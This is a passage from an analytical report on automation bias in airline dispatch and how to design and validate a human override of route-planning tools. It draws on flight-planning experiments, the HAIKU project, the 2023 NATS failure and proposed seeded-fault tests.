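The Case 3 result bears most directly on override, but it is statistically weak. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same thirty pilots, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The difference was four pilots in a group of ten against one in another group of ten. If the design had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about three times in ten.

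The benefit in Case 2 is also less certain than it looks. Layton and colleagues calculated that such a result would arise by chance a little over 4% of the time. Their test is unreliable with counts this small, and an exact calculation gives about 9%. A difference like the one in Case 1 would arise by chance less than half a percent of the time. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that a suggested route changes what people choose, but only weak evidence of how often it leads them to a bad choice.

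The cases also came in a fixed order, so every pilot in the automatic group had seen two sound suggestions before the poor one, which may have made them more trusting. A dispatcher who uses a reliable tool every day will have seen far more than two. But these pilots had about 90 minutes' training on an unfamiliar system, and a dispatcher who had used it for months might have learned that it ignored uncertainty in forecasts.

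Pilots also differ from dispatchers, who plan flights all day and handle many at once. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, concluded from both groups that a computer's recommendation can significantly affect people's decisions if it comes early in their evaluation of the problem. It affects how they read the situation and judge the options, and a poor recommendation can push them strongly towards a poor decision. Since this conclusion also draws on dispatchers, the pilots' behaviour is less likely to have come merely from doing somebody else's job.

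Smith also distinguishes several causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to imagine a situation, fail to predict what their system will do in it, or build the system incorrectly. They may also simplify the task on purpose because of cost, time or the limits of the technology, as when a flight-planning tool treats a forecast as certain. In that case, someone at the company knows about the weakness from the start and could tell the dispatchers.

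Research on other kinds of automation is consistent with Cases 2 and 3. A meta-analysis of many experiments found a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task automation takes over, the more it improves performance and reduces workload when it works, and the more performance suffers when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether this applies to complex real-world work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested it. The dispute matters for dispatch because work in an operations centre is much closer to complex real-world work than to a simple laboratory task.

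### Does explaining the advice help?

One common proposal is to have the tool explain its recommendations. NASA tried this with its Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot use its destination. The planner estimates the risk of each runway within 200 nautical miles, based on the weather, the terrain, the runway itself and the state of the aircraft, and lists the safest first. NASA developed it for a possible future in which airliners fly with fewer pilots and a "super dispatcher" on the ground helps several of them at once.

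Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a study from 2016, had 12 airline pilots play that role. Each worked through six scenarios under time pressure, and in each scenario had to find a runway for six aircraft. The planner's recommendation came with one of three amounts of explanation:

- **Baseline:** the airport, runway, type of approach and distance.
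- **Value:** the same, with a probability such as 55% that the aircraft would land on its first attempt.
- **Logic:** all of this, with a few sentences of reasons.

A failed first attempt here means the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away, which uses fuel but is not an accident. The best runway offered at least an 80% chance of landing on the first attempt for half the aircraft, but only 40% to 65% for the other half.

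Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave no explanation. With no explanation, they checked the airport weather or approach charts behind a recommendation more than 60% of the time, compared with 28% to 44% of the time when the planner showed a probability, with or without reasons. The probability alone reduced checking about as much as the probability with reasons.

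The pilots were more selective about when they searched for other airports. With no explanation from the planner, they looked at alternatives 74% of the time. They did so about as often when it displayed a low chance of success, but only 37% or 38% of the time when it displayed a high chance. With six aircraft to place and little time, it was sensible to concentrate on the flights the planner had marked as risky.

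However, the recommendation and the percentage came from the same calculation. If a wrong weather report had led the planner to pick a bad runway, the planner would probably also have given that runway a high chance of success, and the pilot would have had less reason to check. The planner's warning helps with difficulties it has taken into account. In Case 3 of the Testbed experiment, a percentage calculated from the same forecast would have made the gap between the storms look safe.

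In a study by Sadler and colleagues, pilots followed the planner's recommendation between 73% and 95% of the time, depending on the condition. The amount of explanation had no statistically significant effect, although Sadler and colleagues state in their abstract that pilots agreed with the planner more as explanation increased. Pilots did reject more of the riskier recommendations, and that difference was statistically significant. When the riskier recommendations came with full reasons, only two of the 12 pilots followed every one, compared with five in the baseline condition.

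Each time pilots rejected the planner's advice, they chose a runway that it rated as riskier, because the researchers had built the scenarios so that no option was better by the planner's own measure. The study could therefore record whether pilots accepted good advice, but not whether they would catch bad advice, because it contained none. The rejections are also hard to interpret. In interviews the pilots said they cared whether an airport had services for their airline, which was not among the main factors in the risk estimate, so some of them may have had good reasons to go elsewhere.

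A second NASA study, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017), more closely resembled dispatch work. Four dispatchers and two airline pilots followed up to 30 aircraft from a ground station. Each participant did two 50-minute sessions and had to divert about six flights in each, for reasons such as bad weather, a mechanical fault or a sick passenger.

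One of the sessions added a menu for choosing the type of emergency and a checklist showing which steps belonged to the person and which to the software. It also added a table showing how each airport scored on fuel, distance, medical care and other factors, and how much weight each factor carried. In one example of a medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver. Denver was nearer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne's airport was only three miles from a trauma centre. A dispatcher who thought flying time mattered more could raise its weight and run the search again.

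Participants rated their confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions at an average of 6.33 out of 9 without these features and 7.83 with them. This was the only statistically significant difference among the five comparisons between the two sessions that the paper reports in detail. Average confidence in the planner's recommendations rose from 5.33 to 6.67, but with six participants, that change could easily be due to chance. All six preferred the station with the extra features. One said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

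These opinions don't show whether the diversions were any better. A tool that makes people more confident without making them more accurate would do harm, because confident people have less reason to check. In a separate paper, another team, Strybel and colleagues, reported what the participants did.

Participants also rated whether they would rely on the planner's recommendation "without hesitation", and the averages were between 5 and 6 out of 9. When they imagined a very hard task with little time, the averages rose to 7.33 without the extra features and 8 with them. Relying more on the planner under pressure may well be right if the planner is good. But it also means that a bad recommendation is most likely to get through on a night when storms have closed several airports, which is also when a planner is most likely to meet conditions its designers did not foresee.

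### What carries over to present tools

Layton and colleagues concluded in 1994 that this kind of planning could not be fully automated in the foreseeable future. They were judging the technology of the time, so their conclusion should carry little weight now. A modern planner can use a range of possible forecasts instead of one, which would remove the fault behind Case 3. None of these experiments used a language model or a recommender trained on past decisions, so their results do not show how often today's tools are wrong or how often today's dispatchers would notice.

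The findings about people are less dated, because they concern the order in which people see evidence and how they compare options. A dispatcher who opens a flight and finds a finished route is in the same position as the pilots in the automatic group. Flyways is fairly close to this, since its alerts arrive while the dispatcher is still planning.

In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic, from another supplier, says that flight-planning software now uses machine learning to recommend several solutions for dispatchers to choose from. Layton and colleagues had suggested something similar, hoping that people who had to choose would look harder at the differences. They also warned that people might fixate on the options offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor. Savic also describes dispatch moving from manual checks towards management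 by exception, in which people attend only to the cases that software flags. This would extend the approach of Sadler's pilots, who saved their searching for the aircraft with low percentages, and it has the same weakness, which is that nobody looks closely at a bad plan that the software rates as good.

Better tools make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to catch. The Testbed gave a poor suggestion in one case out of four, often enough to keep a careful pilot suspicious. If a tool errs once in a thousand flights, a dispatcher who handles 20 flights a day would see a mistake about every 50 working days. The lumberjack effect suggests that people would do worse on a flight with such a rare mistake than if they had planned it themselves, but the experiments described here did not test mistakes that rare.

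A language model that condenses NOTAMs raises a harder problem. If the dispatcher reads its summary first, it acts as the early suggestion that Smith warned about. In Case 3, anyone could see on the map that there were storms on either side of the bad route, but a summary that omits a closed runway gives no sign that anything is missing. The pilots' success rate of six in ten on a visible mistake is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well people would catch an omission, although only a test with dispatchers could settle that.

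Dispatchers also need to be able to recognise a good plan in order to catch a bad one, and that skill may fade. In *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, participants planned a flight by hand, practised three times at two-week intervals, and then planned by hand again. One group practised by hand, one only with automation, and one alternated. The group that practised only with automation lost the most skill and had the highest workload in the final session, while the group that practised by hand lost the least. The experiment lasted about eight weeks, whereas some dispatchers have used route recommenders for more than five years. Those dispatchers still do much of the rest of the planning themselves, however.

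## What must a dispatcher be able to do for an override to be real?

A dispatcher who spots a bad route still has to stop it, plan another and get the new plan to everyone who will act on it, usually before a fixed departure time. If any of these steps fails, the aircraft may fly the software's plan even though the dispatcher pressed "reject", which makes the override nominal.

IFALDA does not spell out these steps, and the EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers them only in general terms. HAIKU, a research project on AI assistants for aviation, produced a much longer list. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025 and received about €5.8 million from the EU, according to the European Commission's *HAIKU* page.

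*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) sets out HAIKU's 165 requirements as questions for designers in eight areas: human-centred design (5 questions), roles and responsibilities (30), sense-making (44), communication (21), teamworking (11), errors and failure management (13), competencies and training (18), and organisational readiness (25). These counts add up to 167, not 165.

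HAIKU's trial systems were for cockpits, air traffic control and airports, so its questions weren't written for dispatchers. Those on data, time and staffing still apply almost word for word, though some others, such as those on speech and gestures, matter little at a dispatcher's desk. Design teams found the list useful and changed their prototypes because of it, but Kirwan doesn't report whether people caught more mistakes with the changed versions.

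### Seeing what the tool used

Suppose a tool uses a three-hour-old forecast to propose a route through a gap between two storms, and the latest forecast shows the gap closing. A dispatcher who sees only the route and the minutes it saves has little reason to look further. If the forecast's issue time appears beside the route, the dispatcher can find the fault in seconds.

Several of HAIKU's questions cover this case: whether the user can see which data the software used and which it ignored, whether the user can ask how uncertain the advice is, and whether the user can see what trade-offs the software made. For the storm gap, a useful answer about uncertainty would be the chance that the gap closes before the aircraft arrives.

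Users may care more about a tool's inputs than about how it works. For *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues interviewed 32 airline pilots who had just tried a tool for choosing a diversion airport. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether its figure for fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

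A dispatcher needs more than the tool's own reasons, which may rest on the same bad input as its advice. Kirwan therefore also asks for "unfiltered" displays, which show critical information without any AI processing. In dispatch, these would show the radar picture, the original NOTAMs and the forecast as the weather office issued it.

Message formats affect whether a dispatcher can use those originals. In the compact code that American dispatchers read today, "1/4SM FG VV002" means fog, with visibility of a quarter mile horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A trained dispatcher can read that at a glance, but needs a program to display the same facts from an XML message.

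IFALDA accepts that the content stays the same, but it worries that dispatchers will read more slowly under time pressure and that automated systems, often private ones, will make mistakes when converting messages into XML. If one faulty conversion feeds both the route tool and the dispatcher's screen, the weather display will match the bad route. Keeping the old code is one remedy, though a new dispatcher might read plain words or a graph faster. For override, being able to read the original message without going through the tool matters more than how the message is displayed.

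### Time, authority and another plan

Another question in HAIKU is whether advice arrives early enough for a person to weigh it before acting. That depends partly on what happens if the person does nothing. One HAIKU prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, helps tower controllers decide the order in which aircraft use a single runway. If the controller doesn't respond to a proposed change within a short period, the software makes the change.

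With the same default in dispatch, a new route could replace the old one while the dispatcher was on the phone about another flight. It would be safer to keep the released plan in force until someone accepts the change, at least when the change affects fuel or alternates. But doing nothing is also dangerous if the released route now leads into a storm, so an unanswered alert should go to a colleague after a few minutes.

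Dispatchers also need the authority to refuse a proposal without first proving it wrong. A dispatcher who has watched an airport for years may suspect that fog will arrive earlier than forecast but be unable to prove it. An American dispatcher can decline to sign the release. Where the captain alone has authority, the airline's procedures would have to keep the flight on the ground until the captain has heard the planner's objection. Otherwise a supervisor who wants an on-time departure could send the plan out anyway, and the captain might never learn of the objection.

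When a dispatcher refuses a route, the flight needs another one that the aircraft can fly. If the safer route takes 14 minutes longer, a Boeing 737 burning roughly 90 pounds of fuel a minute would need 1,260 pounds more. If the aircraft is already within 500 pounds of its weight limit, the airline has to leave behind about 760 pounds of passengers, bags or cargo, or plan a fuel stop. A dispatcher who can't arrange either may release the flight on a route they distrust because it is the only one the aircraft can fly.

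### Making the change last

Software that recalculates continuously can undo a person's decision within minutes. Suppose a dispatcher rejects an eastern route at 5:30 and plans a western one. At 5:35 new wind data arrive, and the software again ranks the eastern route best. By then the dispatcher is working on another flight. The software should keep the western route in place and replace it only if the dispatcher approves.

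Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, looked for problems of this kind in the tower assistant. They mapped each step the controller and the software took, then asked what would happen if something went wrong. If a controller disagreed with the sequence and changed it, the software had to adapt. If the link to the display failed, the controller could be looking at an old sequence without knowing it. Training flights that arrived unannounced needed manual entries, which the software had to fit into its sequence.

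These findings come from analysis, so they do not show how often controllers would run into such problems. But in an earlier simulation, some participants missed the arrows that marked a change in sequence. A dispatcher with 20 flights on a spreadsheet could easily miss a similar mark.

The change also has to reach everyone else who works from the plan. If the load sheet still contains the old fuel figure, the crew may calculate take-off performance using the wrong weight. If air traffic control still has the eastern route, controllers will expect the aircraft to fly towards the storm. When Alaska's dispatchers had to copy accepted Flyways routes into the planning system by hand, a rejected route never entered that system. An airline loses this protection if it connects the two systems directly.

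An override can also last too long. If a dispatcher blocks an airport because of fog and goes home without lifting the block, the next shift may not know why the tool never proposes that airport. Each lasting change therefore needs a name, a reason and an expiry time. Kirwan and colleagues suggest adding a short briefing on the software to controllers' handover checklist, and dispatchers could do the same.

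### No penalty for a reasonable refusal

Suppose the dispatcher sends the flight west and the gap between the storms never closes. The flight burns 1,260 pounds of extra fuel, and in the monthly figures, the dispatcher appears to have ignored good advice. If the airline ranks dispatchers by such figures, they will learn to accept routes they doubt. A fair review would judge the override by what the dispatcher could have known at the time.

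Kirwan describes a double bind in which a court, after an accident, may ask people either why they did not recognise that the advice they followed was faulty or why they did not follow good advice. Under the European aviation principle of just culture, organisations learn from honest mistakes instead of punishing them, unless somebody was reckless or meant harm. For this principle to protect dispatchers, the airline has to record what the tool displayed when they made their decision. The airline could still act against a dispatcher who rejects every proposal without reading it.

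### A storm reroute with 40 minutes to go

An override before departure is workable on time if:

time left ≥ noticing + checking + replanning + agreement + refuelling

This example is hypothetical, and its times are assumed. A flight is due to leave at 6:00 p.m., and its release went out at 4:45. At 5:20 the tool reports that storms will block the route and proposes a new one through a gap in the storms. The dispatcher expects the gap to close.

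| Time | Step | Minutes | Minutes left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:20 | The alert appears while the dispatcher is on the telephone | 4 | 36 |
| 5:24 | The dispatcher checks the radar, forecast and reasons, and rejects the route | 6 | 30 |
| 5:30 | The dispatcher plans a western route and checks NOTAMs and alternates | 7 | 23 |
| 5:37 | The dispatcher recalculates fuel and weight | 4 | 19 |
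| 5:41 | The captain hears the reasons and agrees | 5 | 14 |
| 5:46 | The dispatcher issues a new release and updates air traffic control and the load planners | 3 | 11 |
| 5:49 | Ramp staff add the extra fuel | 10 | 1 |

The override works with a minute to spare and takes 25 minutes of the dispatcher's time, from 5:24 to 5:49. If the tool has already calculated the fuel for its own route and the aircraft needs no extra fuel, accepting the proposal after a glance might take nine minutes: one to look, five with the captain and three to reissue the release.

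A storm rarely affects only one flight. If the same dispatcher has three flights due out at 6:00 and refuses all three proposals, the flights will be ready at 5:59, 6:24 and 6:49. Accepting all three after a glance would finish the work by 5:51.

From the second flight on, the override is nominal unless a colleague takes over some of the work or the airline accepts a delay. American law lets the dispatcher hold the flight, so the deadline before departure is commercial, and how real the override is depends on how the airline treats a dispatcher who causes a 24-minute delay. Once the aircraft is in the air, the deadline is set by its fuel and nobody can extend it.

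Better software could also help if it calculated fuel and weight while the dispatcher drew a route, then sent the approved change to every other system. If that cut replanning to three minutes and reissuing to one, and removed the separate fuel calculation, each refusal would take 15 minutes, and the three flights would be ready at 5:49, 6:04 and 6:19. IATA reasonably argues that people will need automated tools to make quick decisions. Dispatchers need those tools as much for routes they draw themselves as for routes the software proposes.

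### Four scopes of override

So far the dispatcher has rejected one route for one flight. Sometimes the fault lies in the settings, in a whole function or in the tool itself, and then a person has to override more than one proposal. The wider the override, the more flights it affects and the more staff it takes, which is a reason to give the wider powers to people who can see the whole operation. IFALDA's request does not separate these scopes. A sensible division would be:

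| Scope | Example | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one suggestion | Refuse a route through a storm gap | The flight's dispatcher; the captain can also refuse the plan |
| Change the constraints and rerun | Keep routes 40 miles from storms, then search again | The dispatcher for their own flights; the chief dispatcher for a setting that affects everyone |
| Take a function back to manual work | Read the original NOTAMs because the summaries have omitted a closure | The dispatcher for their own flights; the chief dispatcher for the whole office |
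| Suspend the tool or hold departures across the network | Stop using a tool that has loaded the wrong aircraft weights | The duty manager of the operations centre, on a warning from any dispatcher |

Changing the constraints is often the quickest fix. In the Flight Planning Testbed, slightly looser limits were enough to produce the safer route. But rerunning with new constraints uses the same model and data, so it won't correct a wrong weather report.

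Existing prototypes differ in what they let users control. Pilots using HAIKU's diversion assistant can change the priority it gives to different goals. Tower controllers can't change the sequence assistant's settings, but they can switch it off.

Switching off a tool for the whole office takes more judgement than refusing one route, because the work goes back to people who may not have time for it. A dispatcher should still be able to hold their own flights while the duty manager decides whether to switch the tool off. SMART belongs to the FAA, so an airline's manager can't suspend it, and the airline also needs a contact at the agency who can act on a warning.

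### When there are too few people to take over

On 28 August 2023, the UK's main air traffic control provider, NATS, had to process flight plans by hand after its software failed. The software was conventional and served controllers, not dispatchers, by extracting the British part of each flight plan and sending it to their screens. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the failure.

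The flight plan for a Los Angeles to Paris flight included the code DVL, which is used for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The plan meant Devil's Lake, but when the software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it treated DVL as Deauville. This put the exit from British airspace before the entry, so the software shut itself down to keep bad data from controllers. The backup took over and ran the same software on the same flight plan, and both systems had shut down within about 20 seconds.

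At a typical busy time the system processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour, with peaks of about 900. Staff could process about 60 an hour by hand. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, which works out at about seven minutes per plan at each terminal. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans.

Controllers could keep working at first because their system held four hours of flight data. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route and height, so staff used most of their manual capacity to update flights already in the air. From 11:00 NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00.

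The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total, but the review found no safety incident resulting directly from it. Working manually at low capacity was safe because somebody had the power to keep other aircraft on the ground. Any airline that relies on manual work as a fallback needs the same power over its own departures.

NATS estimated that about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could provide 80% of the automatic capacity by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS expected that much manual entry to introduce more errors. The independent panel that wrote the review agreed that neither safety nor cost justified a fallback on that scale, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements. On those figures, to break even, the extra staff would have to prevent the whole cost of such a failure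 once every seven to nine years.

An override limited to one flight plan could have ended the failure much sooner. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan came back from the front of the queue and shut it down again. They could have moved that plan into a separate holding queue and processed the rest, but they did not know this would work until the manufacturer told them, about four hours after the failure began. They then fixed the problem quickly. Dispatchers likewise need to know how to set aside a single item, or they may have to do without the whole tool.

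An airline can estimate how many flights its dispatchers could plan by hand. If each flight takes half an hour, a dispatcher with 20 flights in a ten-hour shift has just enough time. In the offices IFALDA describes, with perhaps 200 flights per person, a dispatcher could plan only a tenth of them, not much better than the 7% to 9% that NATS managed. A "return to manual" there would mean cancelling or delaying most flights.

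HAIKU asks whether there are enough skilled people to recover the situation if the AI fails. Dispatchers count only if they are on shift, trained and free. Their backup software also has to differ from the tool that failed, or it may stop for the same reason, as NATS's backup did.

### Tools that leave the person with a plan

Dispatchers find it harder to refuse when the tool supplies a finished plan and they have no alternative ready. Designers can avoid this by changing when the tool gives advice or what it advises on.

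The simplest change is to withhold the recommendation until the dispatcher has made a plan. Some pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggested this. One captain compared it to good practice in the cockpit, where he keeps his opinion to himself so that the first officer will speak freely. Earlier experiments, which Zhang and colleagues review, found that delaying the advice makes people think harder about it, but users like it less. The delay also leaves dispatchers without help while they make the first plan. For a dispatcher with half an hour per flight, it may be worthwhile in a storm but not on a clear day.

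A critiquing tool checks the dispatcher's plan instead of offering its own. For example, the dispatcher draws a western route, and the software warns that the weather at the chosen alternate will be below limits at the time of arrival. A dispatcher who disagrees with the warning still has a complete plan to use, so overriding it takes almost no extra work. Making the plan also keeps the dispatcher in practice for manual work.

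The early evidence comes from blood banks. In *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999), staff identifying antibodies made fewer mistakes with a critic than without one. Those cases had correct answers, whereas two good dispatchers can disagree about a route. A critic in dispatch would also miss any danger its designers had left out, and a busy dispatcher could take the absence of a warning as approval.

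Process support helps with each step of a decision, such as gathering facts and comparing options, without naming a winner. Zhang and colleagues compared it with recommendations in a flight simulator. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a diversion tool:

- **Baseline:** a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and fuel.
- **Recommendations:** the same table, with up to three recommended airports once an emergency began.
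- **Continuous support:** the table throughout the flight, with possible problems in yellow or red and no recommendation.
- **Combined:** continuous support in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the aircraft was due to land there. The tool favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't account for the other aircraft that would also divert there and fill it up. One of the eight pilots with the baseline version chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with six with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with the combined version.

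The increase from one to six is fairly strong evidence that recommendations led pilots to overlook the traffic. The evidence that process support prevents this is weaker, because a difference as large as that between six and three would arise by chance about three times in ten. Continuous support also influenced pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

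In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with the combined version also decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations only, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many had already chosen an airport before the emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their choice. The others had to start checking when the recommendation appeared.

That advantage was less apparent when something interrupted the pilots' preparation, such as an engine failure they had to handle first. Dispatchers face interruptions all day and follow many flights at once, so they may gain less from continuous support than a pilot with one aircraft. They could still use it for the few flights most likely to need a new plan. In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided.

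### Does an easy override waste good advice?

If dispatchers can refuse a proposal with one click, they may reject advice that would have saved fuel or prevented a problem on a flight. The Testbed's suggestions, for instance, helped some pilots avoid a slower route. People may also abandon a tool that is right 99 times in 100. Kirwan reports that many of the pilots and controllers in HAIKU's trials said a single serious mistake would destroy their trust in a tool and stop them using it.

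It would be better to display the time and fuel a refusal would add, for example 14 minutes and 1,260 pounds, than to make refusing harder. Extra steps would also slow down a dispatcher who has found a real fault. If refusing needs a written reason before departure and accepting needs one click, a busy dispatcher has a reason to accept that is unrelated to safety. The written reason should wait until the flight has left. The airline could then look for patterns over many flights, such as a dispatcher who always refuses or a route that everyone refuses.

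The amount of checking could also depend on what the dispatcher wants to do instead. Adding fuel or holding a flight usually leaves more room for error, so one dispatcher should be able to do either immediately. Removing an alternate that the software marks as necessary leaves less room, so it could be reasonable to require a second dispatcher's agreement. Even a cautious choice needs some checking, because extra fuel adds weight and a long detour can use up the reserve the dispatcher was trying to protect.

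## How could an override be shown to work?

The most direct way to validate an override is to give working dispatchers some faulty plans during a realistic shift and count how many they catch, reject and replace in time. IFALDA's wording would also allow a much simpler check that the "reject" button works, which engineers call verification. That check shows that the button meets its specification, but not that dispatchers press it when they should.

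Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar choice for the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff have been trained and warned about automation bias. Or the auditor could test whether staff notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists take less time and expertise than tests, but an airline could satisfy every item while its dispatchers missed most faults. Test results, in turn, may not carry over to another workplace. For dispatch, it would make sense to start with the checklist, since testing people is pointless if the tool gives them no way to refuse a route.

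A signed procedure shows only that the airline has told dispatchers what to do. User satisfaction is also weak evidence that an override works. Pergola (2026), in *ITA Airways adopts AI for more agile dispatch workflows*, gives a favourable account of a dispatch platform at the Italian airline where he works as a dispatcher and instructor. His account suggests that the platform is usable, but it is little evidence of what happens when the output is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote software. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault, so they missed hidden defects while feeling confident. A dispatcher who confirms that the fuel total is under the limit may likewise never check the weight used to calculate it.

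### A shift with planted mistakes

Suppose 24 dispatchers each work two simulated ten-hour shifts of 20 flights, one with the tool and one without. As on a normal day, the telephone rings, load planners revise weights and captains ask for more fuel. On the shift with the tool, testers deliberately put a mistake, called a seeded fault, in four of the 20 plans. Dispatchers know that there may be faults but not how many.

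The faults should differ in kind, because a dispatcher who is good at spotting one may be poor at spotting another:

| Seeded fault | Example | Where a dispatcher could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | The zero fuel weight leaves out 4,000 pounds of cargo | The load planners' latest figure |
| Missed NOTAM | A summary omits a runway closure at the alternate | The original notices |
| Overconfident forecast | The tool treats fog as certain to clear by 9:00, although the forecast gives a 40% chance that it will stay | The weather office's forecast |
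| Invented text | The tool cites a manual paragraph that permits less fuel, but the paragraph does not exist | The operations manual |

Each fault needs some evidence that dispatchers could reach in their normal work. Otherwise the test would only measure luck.

In a precedent from medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, epocrates reports. They caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that a missing NOTAM would be harder to catch than a wrong one, though a dispatcher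 facing a long list of notices has a different task from a physician reading one message.

The same paper found that language models used as checkers have particular trouble detecting omissions, and that five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. An airline scoring a NOTAM summary should therefore have experienced dispatchers list the relevant notices beforehand instead of asking another model whether anything is missing.

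The sample should include both new and veteran dispatchers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A test that used only veterans would have made the problem look much smaller.

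### Why the test needs three arms

Testers should compare the dispatcher alone, the tool alone, and the two together. To test the tool alone, they run it on real past flights without planted faults and have experts score its plans. This measures how often the tool itself makes mistakes, which tests with planted faults cannot do.

Suppose the tool makes a serious mistake on one flight in 200, and dispatchers miss 40% of these. One flight in 500 then leaves with a serious mistake. If dispatchers working alone make such a mistake on one flight in 300, the tool has improved safety. But if they miss 80% of the tool's mistakes, one flight in 250 leaves with a serious mistake, and the airline would have been safer without the tool. This calculation leaves out any new mistakes dispatchers make when they replace a sound plan.

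*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, accounts for those mistakes in its most demanding standard, "synergy". Oversight meets that standard when it reduces both the risks from the AI and the risks that people add by intervening.

Half the dispatchers should work with the tool first and half should work without it first, and the testers should swap two matched sets of flights between the two conditions. This avoids a fixed order, which may have made the pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed more trusting.

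### Four measures

The obvious measure is the share of faults caught. A fault should count as caught only if the dispatcher noticed it and removed it before the release went out. A dispatcher who routinely adds 1,000 pounds to the zero fuel weight will offset an 800-pound underestimate without noticing it. That flight is safe, but it isn't evidence that the dispatcher can catch a wrong weight.

Testers also need to measure how often dispatchers wrongly reject sound plans, since a dispatcher who rejects every plan would catch every fault. Rejecting a plan out of a reasonable preference for another route shouldn't count as wrong. Experts could decide in advance which plans are clearly sound and leave the debatable ones out of this measure.

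The third measure is how long an override takes compared with the time available. Timing should start when the faulty plan appears and end when the corrected one has reached the captain, air traffic control and the load planners. Averages can hide failures. If four overrides take 15, 20, 25 and 60 minutes and each flight has 40 minutes left, the average of 30 minutes is within the limit even though one of the four overrides took too long.

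Finally, experts who don't know which arm a plan came from should judge the quality of each replacement plan by checking its fuel, weight, alternates, weather and NOTAMs. An override can replace one unsafe plan with another, as when a dispatcher rejects a route through a storm but sends the flight to a closed runway.

### Fifty-nine successes in a row

If an override fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

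upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

So 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. To support a claim that the override works at least 95% of the time, testers need 59 successes in a row. For 99% they need 299. If they decide beforehand to tolerate a failure or two, the numbers go up:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support 95% reliability | Trials needed to support 99% reliability |
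|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Requiring 59 trials without a failure would also often reject a good override, since one that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing.

Trials provide less evidence when they are not independent. If 59 dispatchers all catch the same missing runway closure, the airline has learned only that dispatchers catch that closure, which may have been an easy one. Testing one dispatcher on 59 different faults is also limited, because the results describe only that dispatcher. The 24 dispatchers in the example produce 96 chances to catch a fault, but results from the same person tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between each dispatcher's results, the 96 chances are worth about 60 independent trials.

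With four faults per shift, 59 trials take about 15 shifts and 299 take about 75. Testing all eleven of IFALDA's core functions would take about 162 shifts at the 95% standard and 822 at the 99% standard, not counting the comparison shifts. At 200 shifts a year, the 99% standard would occupy one dispatcher for about four years. A large airline or a vendor with many customers could pay for that once, but a small airline probably couldn't, and few companies could repeat it after every update.

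Testing takes much less effort if testers test the software separately from the person using it. The software determines whether a rejected route stays rejected when new winds arrive, or whether a new fuel figure reaches the load planners. A script can try 299 varied cases overnight, and it is reasonable to hold the software to a high standard with no failures in these tests.

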